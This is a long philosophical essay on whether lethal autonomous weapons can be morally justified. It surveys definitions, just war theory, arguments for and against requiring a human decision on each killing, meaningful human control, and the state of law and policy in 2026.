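# Whether lethal autonomous weapons can be morally justified: deterrence, dignity and the fair distribution of risk

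## Autonomous weapons and the rules for killing in war

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, chiefly against missiles and radars, and computer vision has begun to widen the range of targets these weapons can recognise. Most philosophers who have written about killing people with them think it cannot be right. A minority think it is sometimes permissible, and some of them think it is a duty in certain cases. Both groups take their vocabulary from military engineering and from just war theory, the branch of moral philosophy that covers when a state may fight and whom its soldiers may kill.

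### What makes a weapon autonomous

In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by a human operator. Others, including campaigners for a ban, have adopted much the same wording. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the department's revised directive of 2023 changes the definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator", which makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in which states discuss these weapons at the United Nations, comes close to the American wording and clarifies that a weapon can qualify even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

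People still make some of the decisions when an autonomous weapon is used. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus gives the example of a weapon programmed to find and destroy enemy tanks. A person decides that tanks are the target and releases the weapon, but nobody decides which tank it will hit, or where or when. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports a similar case from the war in Ukraine, in which Russian operators directed a drone towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and its software then appears to have chosen what to strike, probably the propane tanks. Three civilians died. The reconstruction relies on wreckage and on Ukrainian specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

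Military writers describe a human's role in an attack in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A human is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can veto an attack the weapon would otherwise carry out, and out of the loop if neither applies.

A remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper keeps a human in the loop. Its crew may sit on another continent, but they pick the target and fire the missile, so in this respect the Reaper is more like a manned bomber than an autonomous weapon. The automatic guns that defend warships against missiles have two modes, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) explains in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*. Normally an operator identifies each incoming missile or aircraft and fires. If too many arrive at once, the operator switches to an automatic mode in which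 the computer does the targeting and firing. The operator is then on the loop, with a switch to override the computer. The American definition of autonomous weapons covers this arrangement too. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes a clause that includes weapons whose operators can override them. But the reference entry *Warfare* (2026) points out that humans are far worse than the machine at monitoring and reacting in systems of this kind, so an override may come too late to stop an attack.

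A loitering munition, a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, can strike without a human approving the specific target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys a certain type of radar in this way. Horowitz notes that it will attack whether the radar is on a military base or on the roof of a school.

It is hard to say whether a mine is an autonomous weapon. Once a soldier has laid it, it explodes under whoever treads on it, perhaps years later, without any further human decision. Yet it seems odd to say that a pressure plate "selects" anything, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not apply to mines. Leveringhaus would call a mine automated. He keeps "autonomous" for systems that respond more flexibly to their surroundings and are therefore harder to predict, though he admits that the boundary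 is fluid. He also thinks that the comparison with mines should worry people. An autonomous submarine that nobody could recall at the end of a war could go on killing, which is the main problem with mines, and it would have much more firepower.

Homing missiles are also hard to classify. A pilot who launches one at an aircraft beyond his sight has chosen the target, and the missile finds it alone. Most people do not call such a missile autonomous, but Horowitz observes that if homing counts as selecting a target, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

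A weapon's hardware also doesn't always show where it falls on this scale. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, an American drone that can complete a whole mission by itself. The head of the company that makes it says an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Under different orders, the same drone could fly with its operator on the loop. Moral claims about autonomous weapons are therefore best understood as claims about how they are used.

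### Acting unsupervised and choosing one's own ends

"Autonomous" has an older meaning in philosophy. An autonomous person governs himself. He can reflect on his aims, adopt some and give up others, which is why we can hold him responsible for what he does. A weapon only has to work without supervision to be autonomous in the military sense. The Harpy does this, but it has no aims to reflect on. *Warfare* puts imaginary weapons with something like moral agency in a separate class, "a loop of its own", and adds that none exists.

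The two senses are easy to confuse, and both critics and defenders of autonomous weapons can be misled. A critic who pictures a machine with its own purposes may conclude that no human decided to kill, or that the machine would have to take the blame, when in fact somebody specified the targets and released the weapon. A defender with the same picture may credit the machine with a good soldier's judgement or capacity for mercy. Horowitz reports the view that part of the worry about accountability comes from imagining these weapons as agents rather than tools. That seems right but incomplete. Unlike a rifle, an autonomous weapon may pick one man out of a group, and calling it a tool does not settle whether people may use such a tool to kill.

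### Who may be killed, and how

Just war theory distinguishes the justice of going to war (*jus ad bellum*) from the justice of conduct in war (*jus in bello*). The debate on autonomous weapons is mostly about conduct in war.

The central notion in the rules for killing in war is liability. People ordinarily have a right not to be attacked, and a person is liable to be killed if he has lost that right through his conduct or status in a war. Liability differs from desert, since a frightened conscript about to throw a grenade may not deserve any harm, yet the soldier who shoots him does him no wrong. A fighter stops being liable and regains his protection if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

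Three rules govern the attack itself. Distinction requires that soldiers attack only legitimate targets, which on the usual view means combatants and military objects. Necessity requires that they use only as much force as the military aim needs. In Leveringhaus's example, burning a man to death with a flamethrower would be excessive if a single shot would stop him. Proportionality limits the incidental harm that an attack may do to civilians, which must not be excessive in relation to what the attack achieves.

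The rule of proportionality allows some civilians to be killed even though they are not liable. Suppose that a pilot bombs a munitions factory and foresees that people living nearby will be killed. According to the political theorist Michael Walzer in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he may do so if he does not intend their deaths or use them as a means, the harm is proportionate, and he takes due care to avoid it. Bombing the houses to frighten the enemy into surrender would be wrong even if fewer people died, because the plan would work through their deaths. The neighbours have lost no rights in either case, so the justification for killing them as a side effect has to come from the importance of the target and the care that the attacker took.

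The GGE on LAWS states in its draft that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Morally, too, the question is whether the person who releases a weapon has good enough grounds to expect its attacks to satisfy the rules, not whether the weapon itself "obeys" the principle of proportionality. That person can improve those grounds by restricting the kinds of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks. Sufficient grounds are fairly easy to establish for a weapon that hunts submarines in remote waters, but not for one that hunts insurgents in a town. Leveringhaus finds it hard to see how a machine could ever judge that a given person is a combatant, but accepts that machines can identify tanks, missiles and submarines far more reliably.

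### Soldiers on the wrong side

Philosophers disagree about which soldiers are liable to be killed. Walzer argues that soldiers on both sides are legitimate targets, whatever their cause. A man who takes up arms becomes dangerous to others and gives up his immunity from attack in exchange for the right to attack them. He seldom chose the war and often cannot judge whether it is just. He fights as an instrument of his state, and its leaders are responsible for the crime of starting an unjust war. This doctrine is called the moral equality of combatants.

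Revisionists deny that merely posing a threat makes a person liable to be killed. The best known of them, Jeff McMahan, argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that a person becomes liable through responsibility for an *unjust* threat. Outside war, a guard who draws his gun on an armed robber keeps his right to life, and a robber who then shoots him cannot plead self-defence. On McMahan's account, putting both parties in uniform does not change this. It follows that soldiers who defend their country against conquest are not legitimate targets, and that invaders wrong these soldiers by killing them, even if the invaders respect every rule of conduct.

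Critics reply that soldiers are often conscripts, deceived by their governments and sure that they are in the right. Revisionists can grant this and say that it excuses an unjust soldier without giving him a right to kill. A more practical worry is that every army believes in its own cause, so a rule that only the just side may kill would restrain nobody. McMahan largely accepts this as a point about law and thinks the laws of war should go on treating both sides alike. His view also has a problem that Walzer's avoids. If liability to attack depends on responsibility, it may extend to some civilians who contribute to an unjust war and exclude some soldiers who contribute almost nothing.

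This older dispute affects what an autonomous weapon would have to recognise. On Walzer's view, liability to be killed depends on status as a combatant, which has outward signs such as a uniform, an openly carried rifle or a tank. On the revisionist view, it depends on responsibility for a wrong, which no sensor detects. An infantryman cannot see it either, so he relies on a judgement about the war that someone made before he arrived, and a weapon's programmer can rely on the same judgement. More importantly, revisionists hold that soldiers whose cause is unjust generally may not kill those who justly resist them, whatever weapons they use. The question whether autonomous killing is permissible then arises mainly for the side whose cause is just. Leveringhaus adopts Walzer's distinction between combatants and non-combatants for convenience and expects many of the problems to arise on either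 view.

### What exactly is in dispute

In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that take lives without human involvement politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and said that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus objects that the case for prohibition does not follow, since not everything repugnant ought to be illegal. Defenders of these weapons can just as easily mistake support for one claim for support for another, so it helps to distinguish three of their claims.

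The weakest claim is that killing with an autonomous weapon is sometimes morally permissible. One sound case would establish this, however many atrocities were committed with such weapons. A stronger claim is that such killing is sometimes required, so that a commander would do wrong by sending soldiers or a piloted drone instead, or by doing nothing. Showing this requires comparing the weapon with all of the commander's alternatives. Duncan MacIntosh makes the stronger claim in "Fire and Forget" (2021). Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend the weakest claim in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), and add that the public has a responsibility to regulate how manufacturers design and build the weapons.

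The claim that autonomous weapons should be legal is of another kind, because a law applies to aggressors and careless armies as well as to the conscientious commander of the philosophers' examples. Someone might accept that autonomous killing is permissible in rare cases and still want a ban, on the ground that states would abuse any exception. Someone else might think it always wrong and oppose a ban as unenforceable. (States have so far settled on neither course: in November 2026, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported, they agreed to two more years of work without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.)

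Objections to autonomous weapons also differ in whether improving the weapons or their use could answer them. A contingent objection rests on how the weapons work or how people use them now. An in-principle objection would apply even to a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier and always stopped when its operator told it to. Horowitz draws much the same distinction when he separates how effective the weapons would be from whether they are inherently wrong. If only contingent objections succeed, the right response is to restrict the weapons while the defects last. A successful in-principle objection could justify giving them up permanently.

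Contingent objections can be serious too. A defect that nobody knows how to fix is reason enough to keep a weapon out of a city. Some contingent objections are political, such as the worry that governments would go to war more readily if machines did the fighting, and better sensors would not answer them. In-principle objections need not be absolute. Leveringhaus thinks that something is lost when no human can relent at the last moment, however good the machine, but he allows that saving enough lives might make up for the loss.

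There are three main arguments for lethal autonomous weapons. The first is that they improve deterrence, because a threat that a person might shrink from carrying out becomes credible once a machine will carry it out. The second is more defensive, and holds that death by an autonomous weapon can be no less dignified than death at human hands. The third is about risk. War exposes civilians to the danger of unjust death whoever does the fighting, and Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons are permissible if they distribute that danger fairly. The two standard objections are that a human must decide on each killing and that someone must be answerable for it. Opponents usually present both as objections in principle.

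## The view that a human must decide on every killing

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a scholar of international law, and the philosopher Peter Asaro hold that a human must decide on each use of lethal force, close to the time it takes effect. They expect machines to make mistakes, but their requirement does not depend on this. Even an autonomous weapon that killed only people who were liable to be killed would violate the requirement, because nobody would have decided that those particular people should die.

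### The last chance to reconsider

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a mission in Afghanistan on which a little girl with a herd of goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her. Devitt (2021) retells the story in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* and notes that an autonomous weapon might have targeted the girl, perhaps legally.

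O'Connell's "Banning Autonomous Killing" (2014) gives a reason for wanting a person with a conscience on the spot. A decision to kill rests on beliefs about the target and about what the killing will achieve, and these can become false before the weapon strikes. The target may surrender, a child may walk up, or the fighting may end. The moment just before the strike is the last at which anyone can take such changes into account, or simply refuse to kill. A commander who uses a weapon with no person deciding at that moment gives up the chance to find out that the killing has become wrong. On O'Connell's view, the commander abdicates his responsibility rather than delegating it, because a machine, unlike a junior officer, has no conscience.

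In 2013 Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, made the related point that compassion and intuition belong in decisions about life and death (reported in Perišić, 2025, *Killed by Robot or Human*). He conceded that a given soldier may lack both, whereas a machine certainly does.

A soldier who is free to reconsider may change a good decision to a bad one, out of panic or a wish for revenge. The requirement for a human decision can allow for this by giving the person only the power to withhold approval. The weapon then attacks only when its rules permit it and a human agrees, so the human can prevent wrongful attacks without adding any that the rules forbid. This is probably the best version of the argument, but a crew that must approve every shot at a salvo of incoming missiles may approve some too late. MacIntosh goes further and denies that the last moment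 is the right time to decide, since a person can decide in advance and leave the rest to a machine.

### Asaro and the Martens clause

In "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012), Asaro starts from the law of war, which he argues presupposes human combatants. As Perišić summarises him, a combatant must work through several layers of interpretation and judgement to establish that someone is a legitimate target, and robots cannot do this. Asaro also sets conditions for the human's role, which Devitt quotes in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). The person who verifies the target and starts the attack must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision, conditions that many attacks approved by a human would not meet.

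The text of the law only partly supports Asaro. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions imposes duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and presumably only people can have such duties. But a person may finish planning an attack hours before it happens, and the protocol sets no limit on this interval.

Asaro therefore also relies on public morality, which can enter the law through the Martens clause. The clause first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. Where treaties don't cover some conduct, it protects combatants and civilians under the "laws of humanity" and the requirements of the public conscience. In "Jus Nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause" (2016), Asaro argues that public morality already requires human control over lethal force. He thinks the clause gives states reason to codify that requirement in an explicit rule, and that they should do so.

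Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only help them interpret other rules. What the public conscience requires is also uncertain. In a poll that Ipsos conducted for campaigners across 28 countries in late 2020, 61 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. But Horowitz found in "Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate" (2016) that Americans became more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Asaro distinguishes conscience from opinion, and thinks public discussion and moral reflection reveal conscience better than polls do. This distinction gives him an answer to Horowitz's result, but it also makes it harder to check whether the public conscience supports his view.

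*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, defends a similar rule on different grounds. The writer advocates a ban but doubts that the existing law of war implies one, because human soldiers also distinguish imperfectly between fighters and civilians, and a commander who knows a machine's limits might take a calculated risk with it, as he does with troops. The essay therefore presents human control as a new principle that was not needed until machines became plausible candidates for making lethal decisions.

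The author acknowledges that the principle is new, but a person who does not share the author's repugnance still needs a reason to adopt it. The essay offers a reason based on how wars end. War has so far consisted of deliberate human acts, and the people who commit them feel the burden and can at some point decide that there has been enough killing. If machines did the killing, that burden might no longer restrain anyone. This is a serious worry about an army of machines, but it is a weaker objection to a single autonomous weapon in a war that people otherwise fight themselves.

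### The position of the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in upholding the laws of war, uses much of the same language. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) quotes the ICRC's November 2026 statement that states must never leave life-and-death decisions to machines. The ICRC's president also raised the matter at the UN Security Council that month, in a speech whose title rules out any weapon beyond "the limits of human control".

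The rules the ICRC proposes are narrower. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Its arguments against weapons that target people are mostly about consequences. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to acquire these weapons.

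Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions. The ICRC wants to limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the time a weapon finds it. *Meaningful Human Command* notes that the ICRC has also called for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

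Tanks and warships have crews, however. An autonomous weapon that sinks a warship kills sailors without a human having decided on each death, and the ICRC's proposal would allow this if the other conditions were met. It is easier to defend than a ban on all autonomous killing, because warships are easier to recognise than fighters. But anyone who thinks a human must decide on every killing should find the proposal insufficient.

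### What makes control meaningful

A person can be in the loop and still have little control over an attack. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They approved the attack, but they relied on the mistaken classification and had hardly any time to question it.

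Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to demand more than this. Accounts of what it requires vary widely. On a strict reading, a human must examine each target and start each attack. Horowitz and Scharre propose a looser standard in "Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems" (2015). Operators should make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge that the attack is lawful, and be properly trained with a weapon that engineers have tested. Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty, likewise treats users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of control in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), and argues that accountability is impossible without such control.

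"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the most influential philosophical account of such control. It borrows from theories of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is his own and responds to reasons. A driver has this sort of control over his driving if he would swerve whenever a pedestrian stepped out, rather than drive straight on regardless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to whole systems of people and machines, and arrive at two conditions, neither of which mentions loops.

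The first condition, which they call *tracking*, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. For a weapon, these include the reasons behind distinction, necessity and proportionality. A weapon that hits the right target does not meet the condition unless its behaviour depends on these reasons, so that it would have held fire if the man in its sights had dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

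The other condition is *tracing*. At least one human involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. Tracing allows for a gap in time between a person's choice and the harm that results. A drunk driver may be incapable of responding to anything at the moment he hits a pedestrian, but we trace the accident to his choice to drink when he knew that he would drive.

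An attack can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. For example, a naval officer might have to keep enemy submarines out of a strait. She has trained for months with an underwater drone that recognises submarines by their sound, and she knows which vessels it tends to confuse. She orders it to sink any submarine of a particular class that enters the strait in the next two days. On the second night it sinks one. Nobody is watching, and nobody could call off the attack, because the drone is too deep to receive a radio signal. The tracing condition is still met, because the attack traces back to an officer who understood the weapon and knows that she will have to answer for what it does.

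Whether the drone tracks the officer's reasons depends on further facts. Suppose the two governments agreed to a ceasefire on the first evening. The ceasefire is an excellent reason not to sink the submarine, but the drone cannot respond to it. A drone that surfaced every hour to check for an order to stop would track the officer's reasons better, though still imperfectly, and nobody would be watching at the moment of impact even then.

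Critics can use the account against most autonomous weapons. Devitt describes the argument that a weapon which starts attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment is not under meaningful human control, because it cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adapt when the morally relevant facts change. This seems right about existing weapons in towns, but the objection would not apply to a sufficiently responsive machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions therefore support careful limits on autonomous weapons without implying that a human must decide on every killing. The account also leaves open the awkward question of whose reasons a weapon should track when its commander's orders conflict with the law.

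### Whether a veto is enough

Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons with humans out of the loop, but he thinks some weapons with a human on the loop are morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. He also does not think unpredictability always rules a weapon out, even if the weapon keeps learning. His position partly preserves O'Connell's last chance, because a person can still stop the attack, but it does not require anyone to approve each shot.

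It is hard to say when a person really is on the loop. *Warfare* describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area and that a commander can switch off. If an off switch is enough, almost any weapon qualifies. The drone that surfaces every hour has a human on the loop for only a few minutes at a time. A veto can also be useless in practice. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* points out that people supervising automatic defences have often failed to stop mistaken attacks, with deadly results. A prohibition along Miller's lines would therefore have to specify how much time and information the supervisor needs. Under a strict standard, many weapons that now count as supervised would probably be prohibited.

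### Shells and cruise missiles

Armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back. A howitzer shell may be in the air for a minute. A cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, and crews can redirect only the newer models on the way. A child may walk into the target building in the meantime. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* observes that people have generally regarded such a death as terrible but not immoral, provided that the attackers did the best they could with what they knew. If killing without a human decision at the last moment were always an abdication, O'Connell's argument would rule out most artillery as well as autonomous weapons.

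A defender of the requirement can reply that a human has chosen the target of a shell or a cruise missile. Somebody looked at the evidence about a particular building and judged it a legitimate target. When an operator releases a loitering munition such as the Harpy, people have judged only that it may attack radars of a certain type, and nobody has considered the particular radar it hits. The difference is important, and it explains why a weapon's inability to turn back does not make it autonomous.

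The reply nevertheless changes the requirement. It is now enough that someone has considered the particular target, however long ago, and that judgement can be badly out of date by the time the missile arrives. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon for five minutes over a trench he is observing has much fresher information than someone who picked a building the day before for a missile that flies for an hour to reach it. Yet only the missile has a target that a human chose. Artillery also fires at areas. A gunner who shells a wood because enemy troops are in it has not chosen any of the men he kills. If choosing the wood counts as choosing the target, it is hard to see why choosing a small area for an autonomous weapon does not.

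*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* raises a further problem for the view it defends. Suppose a missile were improved so that it examined the target as it approached and diverted to open ground if it detected people nearby. It would kill fewer civilians than a missile that always strikes. But it would in effect be deciding whether to kill, too quickly for a human to intervene. The best answer is probably to let a machine call off an attack that a human has ordered, but not begin one. The essay itself makes an exception for the automatic guns that defend ships, as long as people supervise them closely and switch them on only when warned of an attack.

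### Law and policy in late 2026

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, and the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. The documents that states have agreed on mostly call for human control or judgement, without requiring a human to decide on each attack.

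The most detailed of these is the report that the convention's expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, describes a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law. The report also lists ways of exercising that control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in an earlier round the chair asked delegations whether the law always requires control while the weapon selects and attacks its target. He suggested that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly instead, before the weapon selects its target.

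States have not settled whether a human must decide on every killing. Türkiye said it understood the report to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its forms and methods. Austria, which holds that humans must always remain in control, complained that a few delegations had insisted on deleting important paragraphs at the last minute. Because the group works by consensus, its text had to be acceptable to all of them.

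The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without adopting a rule on control. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Any one of the 128 member states can block a decision. States agreed on two more years of work, in which the experts are to develop an instrument and, according to Anews, recommend whether it should be legally binding.

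The UN General Assembly has gone further in calling for negotiations, though its resolutions do not bind states. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the convention's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on one. These calls leave negotiators to decide how much human control to require.

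American policy is more explicit. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement by deciding when and where to use an autonomous weapon, and against what kind of target. The directive does not require someone to approve each attack, since it also sets out how officials must review and authorise autonomous weapons.

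## The view that a killing may be decided in advance and left to a machine

O'Connell and Asaro want a person to decide whether to kill close to the moment when the weapon does so. In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh (2021) argues that this is sometimes the wrong time to decide. On this view, a commander who has thought an attack through may release an autonomous weapon and leave it to finish, and sometimes she does better to make it impossible to recall.

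### Control by morality

MacIntosh asks us to choose between a bad man who would kill somebody who does not deserve it and a good robot that would kill only somebody who does. (For his purpose, it would be enough that the person is liable to be killed, even if he does not deserve it.) We would pick the robot, and MacIntosh infers that "meaningful human control" is not what matters. He proposes "meaningful moral control" instead, meaning that the right thing happens, whatever makes it happen.

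MacIntosh had used a similar phrase in a footnote to *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016). Horowitz had imagined a machine that serves as a general while a human soldier carries out its orders to kill, and the worry was that this might leave too little human control. MacIntosh thought it mattered more whether there was enough "control by morality". He suggested there might even be more of it than under a human general, since people are biased, get tired and overreact.

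The choice between the robot and the bad man shows that human control is not the only thing that matters, but it leaves out options where human control could still matter, such as a good robot that a decent person can stop. "Moral control" is also an odd name for MacIntosh's idea, because morality cannot itself steer a weapon. Somebody must have grounds for expecting the weapon to do the right thing, and O'Connell could say that a person watching the target provides the best grounds.

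Who decides on a killing may also matter, not just the outcome. A court and a mob may hang the same guilty man, and most people would think the mob did wrong. If killing in war were like carrying out a sentence, who decided would bear on whether the killing was right. But soldiers do not pass sentence on each enemy they shoot. A gunner who shells a wood gets his authority from his orders, and a commander who releases an autonomous weapon can claim the same authority for what it does.

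MacIntosh then divides the demand for a last-minute decision into three questions about a weapon that has followed its program and is about to kill: whether anyone should review the decision to let it, whether the reviewer should reverse that decision, and whether the reviewer should be a person or the weapon itself. MacIntosh uses a series of cases to show that a review can do harm, although it may seem that a review would either confirm the attack harmlessly or save lives by catching a mistake.

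### When a last look does harm

In MacIntosh's planning case, a commander expects to understand the situation best when she releases the weapon. Later she will face confusing reports and temptations that she now thinks she should resist. She therefore makes a plan and keeps to it, reminding herself that she was probably better placed to judge when she made it. MacIntosh takes this account of why it can be rational to stick to a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman. He adds in his 2016 article that a weapon's programmers can work at leisure, with colleagues checking their work and others examining it for bias, so that the weapon acts in battle on judgements people formed away from the fighting.

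Psychology gives this some support. In "The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons", Heller (2023) argues that critics of these weapons imagine an idealised soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, is immune to negative emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of research suggest that no such soldiers exist. But the commander who plans a strike is also fallible. Her surveillance may be a day old, and she may be fonder of her plan than the evidence warrants. The person who looks last usually has the newest information about the target, so any advantage the planner has probably lies in calmer judgement rather than better knowledge.

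MacIntosh's next case, about long-term effects, uses the old justification for bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, that the bombs would save more lives than they took. He does not endorse this as history. A commander who believed it would still feel horror at the immediate deaths and might want to radio the planes to turn back, but MacIntosh thinks the commander should not call them back.

The example is an unfortunate one, because the plan worked through the deaths of civilians. Walzer's rule forbids that however many lives it saves, and a commander who lost his nerve would then have done the right thing. The example could be changed to an attack on a naval base. Even so, a reviewer who gave the later benefits their proper weight would let the planes fly on, so the review does harm only if horror is likely to distort it. Like the planning case, this one depends on how often people who look again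 get it wrong. (MacIntosh adds threats that work only because the enemy expects no second thoughts, which raise problems of their own.)

MacIntosh also points out that strictly requiring a last look would prohibit guns as well as artillery, since nobody can call back a bullet. A defender of the requirement can reply that the decision need only come as late as the weapon allows. MacIntosh has a variant that counters this reply, in which engineers could give a weapon a radio link for calling it back, but the enemy might break into the link and use the weapon for his own ends. Making a later decision possible would create that danger.

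This seems to be his best case, since it doesn't assume any weakness in the person who reviews the attack. How widely it applies depends on how the link is designed. If the link can carry only an order to stop, an enemy who breaks into it can save himself but cannot turn the weapon on anyone else.

### What a chance to recall is worth

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the first decision was wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, and *L* the number of lives that this saves. Let *e* be the chance that the reviewer calls off an attack that was right, and *B* the number of lives that this costs. A chance to recall the weapon is worth having if

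*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *e* × *B*.

Suppose the reviewer catches eight mistakes in ten (*d* = 0.8) and wrongly stops one sound attack in ten (*e* = 0.1), and ten lives are at stake either way. If the first decision has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the option of recall saves 0.4 lives on average and loses 0.95, so the commander should do without it. If that chance is 20 per cent, recall saves 1.6 lives on average and loses 0.8. Recall saves more lives than it loses when the chance of error is above about 11 per cent.

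The delay between decision and strike can therefore determine whether an attack is justified. MacIntosh is right that a weapon which strikes seconds after the decision differs only in degree from one that strikes days or years later, but the risk of error grows with the delay. If an attack was certainly right at the start and each hour brings a 2 per cent chance that something makes it wrong, the chance of error is about 11 per cent after six hours. A shell lands long before then, whereas a loitering weapon may still be searching for a target.

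The commander could also try to reduce wrongful recalls by allowing a recall only for reasons she lists beforehand, such as a ceasefire, a surrender or the arrival of civilians. If only one sound attack in fifty were then wrongly recalled, a chance to recall would be worth having even when the first decision was 95 per cent likely to be right. That chance is worth less if the enemy can break into the link. In the 20 per cent case, recall saves a net 0.8 lives, and a 2 per cent chance that an enemy seizes the weapon and kills forty people would cancel the gain.

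One might object that the sum gives equal weight to the people the attack would wrongly kill and the people nobody would save if it stopped. Many philosophers think killing is worse than failing to save. If a wrongful killing counts more than about 2.4 times as much as a failure to save, recall is worth having in the 5 per cent case too.

MacIntosh himself distinguishes good reasons for a recall from bad ones. A commander who foresaw that she would feel compassion, and decided to go ahead anyway, should not stop the attack because she now feels it. But she should reconsider if she learns that many more people will die than she predicted. He even says that if a slow weapon cannot turn back, there may be an obligation to warn the target, provided a signal can arrive first. This concedes much of what O'Connell wants, because a commander can learn of such changes only if someone or something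 is still watching.

### The commander that the argument assumes

MacIntosh assumes an unusually good commander in these cases, one who is rational, has morally acceptable goals and seeks to maximise expected moral value. For each option, she multiplies the moral value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. She uses the best information she can get and takes distinction, necessity and proportionality into account.

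MacIntosh also stipulates that in his cases being ready to reconsider would lower expected moral value. It follows almost at once that this commander should not be ready to reconsider. The remaining questions are how often real commanders are in such a situation and whether they can tell when they are.

An overconfident commander will usually think her original judgment was best. A commander fighting an unjust war has a worse problem, since on McMahan's view nearly all of her attacks on enemy soldiers are wrong. A chance to call off an attack is therefore valuable in principle, but a reviewer who shares her cause probably won't take it. A government writing rules for its whole army, or states negotiating a treaty, must allow for both kinds of commander.

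Even without the assumption, a commander may release the weapon and leave it alone if she has good grounds to think that her decision is sound and that a late review is more likely to spoil it than to correct it. This is enough to refute the view that a human must always decide at the last moment. It doesn't show that a commander has such grounds in a particular case, and her confidence in herself is poor evidence that she does.

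Even an ideal commander would face another difficulty. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law of war better than soldiers do. They point out that the law permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but does not require them to. In their view, this freedom to hold back helps keep war humane, and autonomous weapons lack it because they systematically use all the force the law allows.

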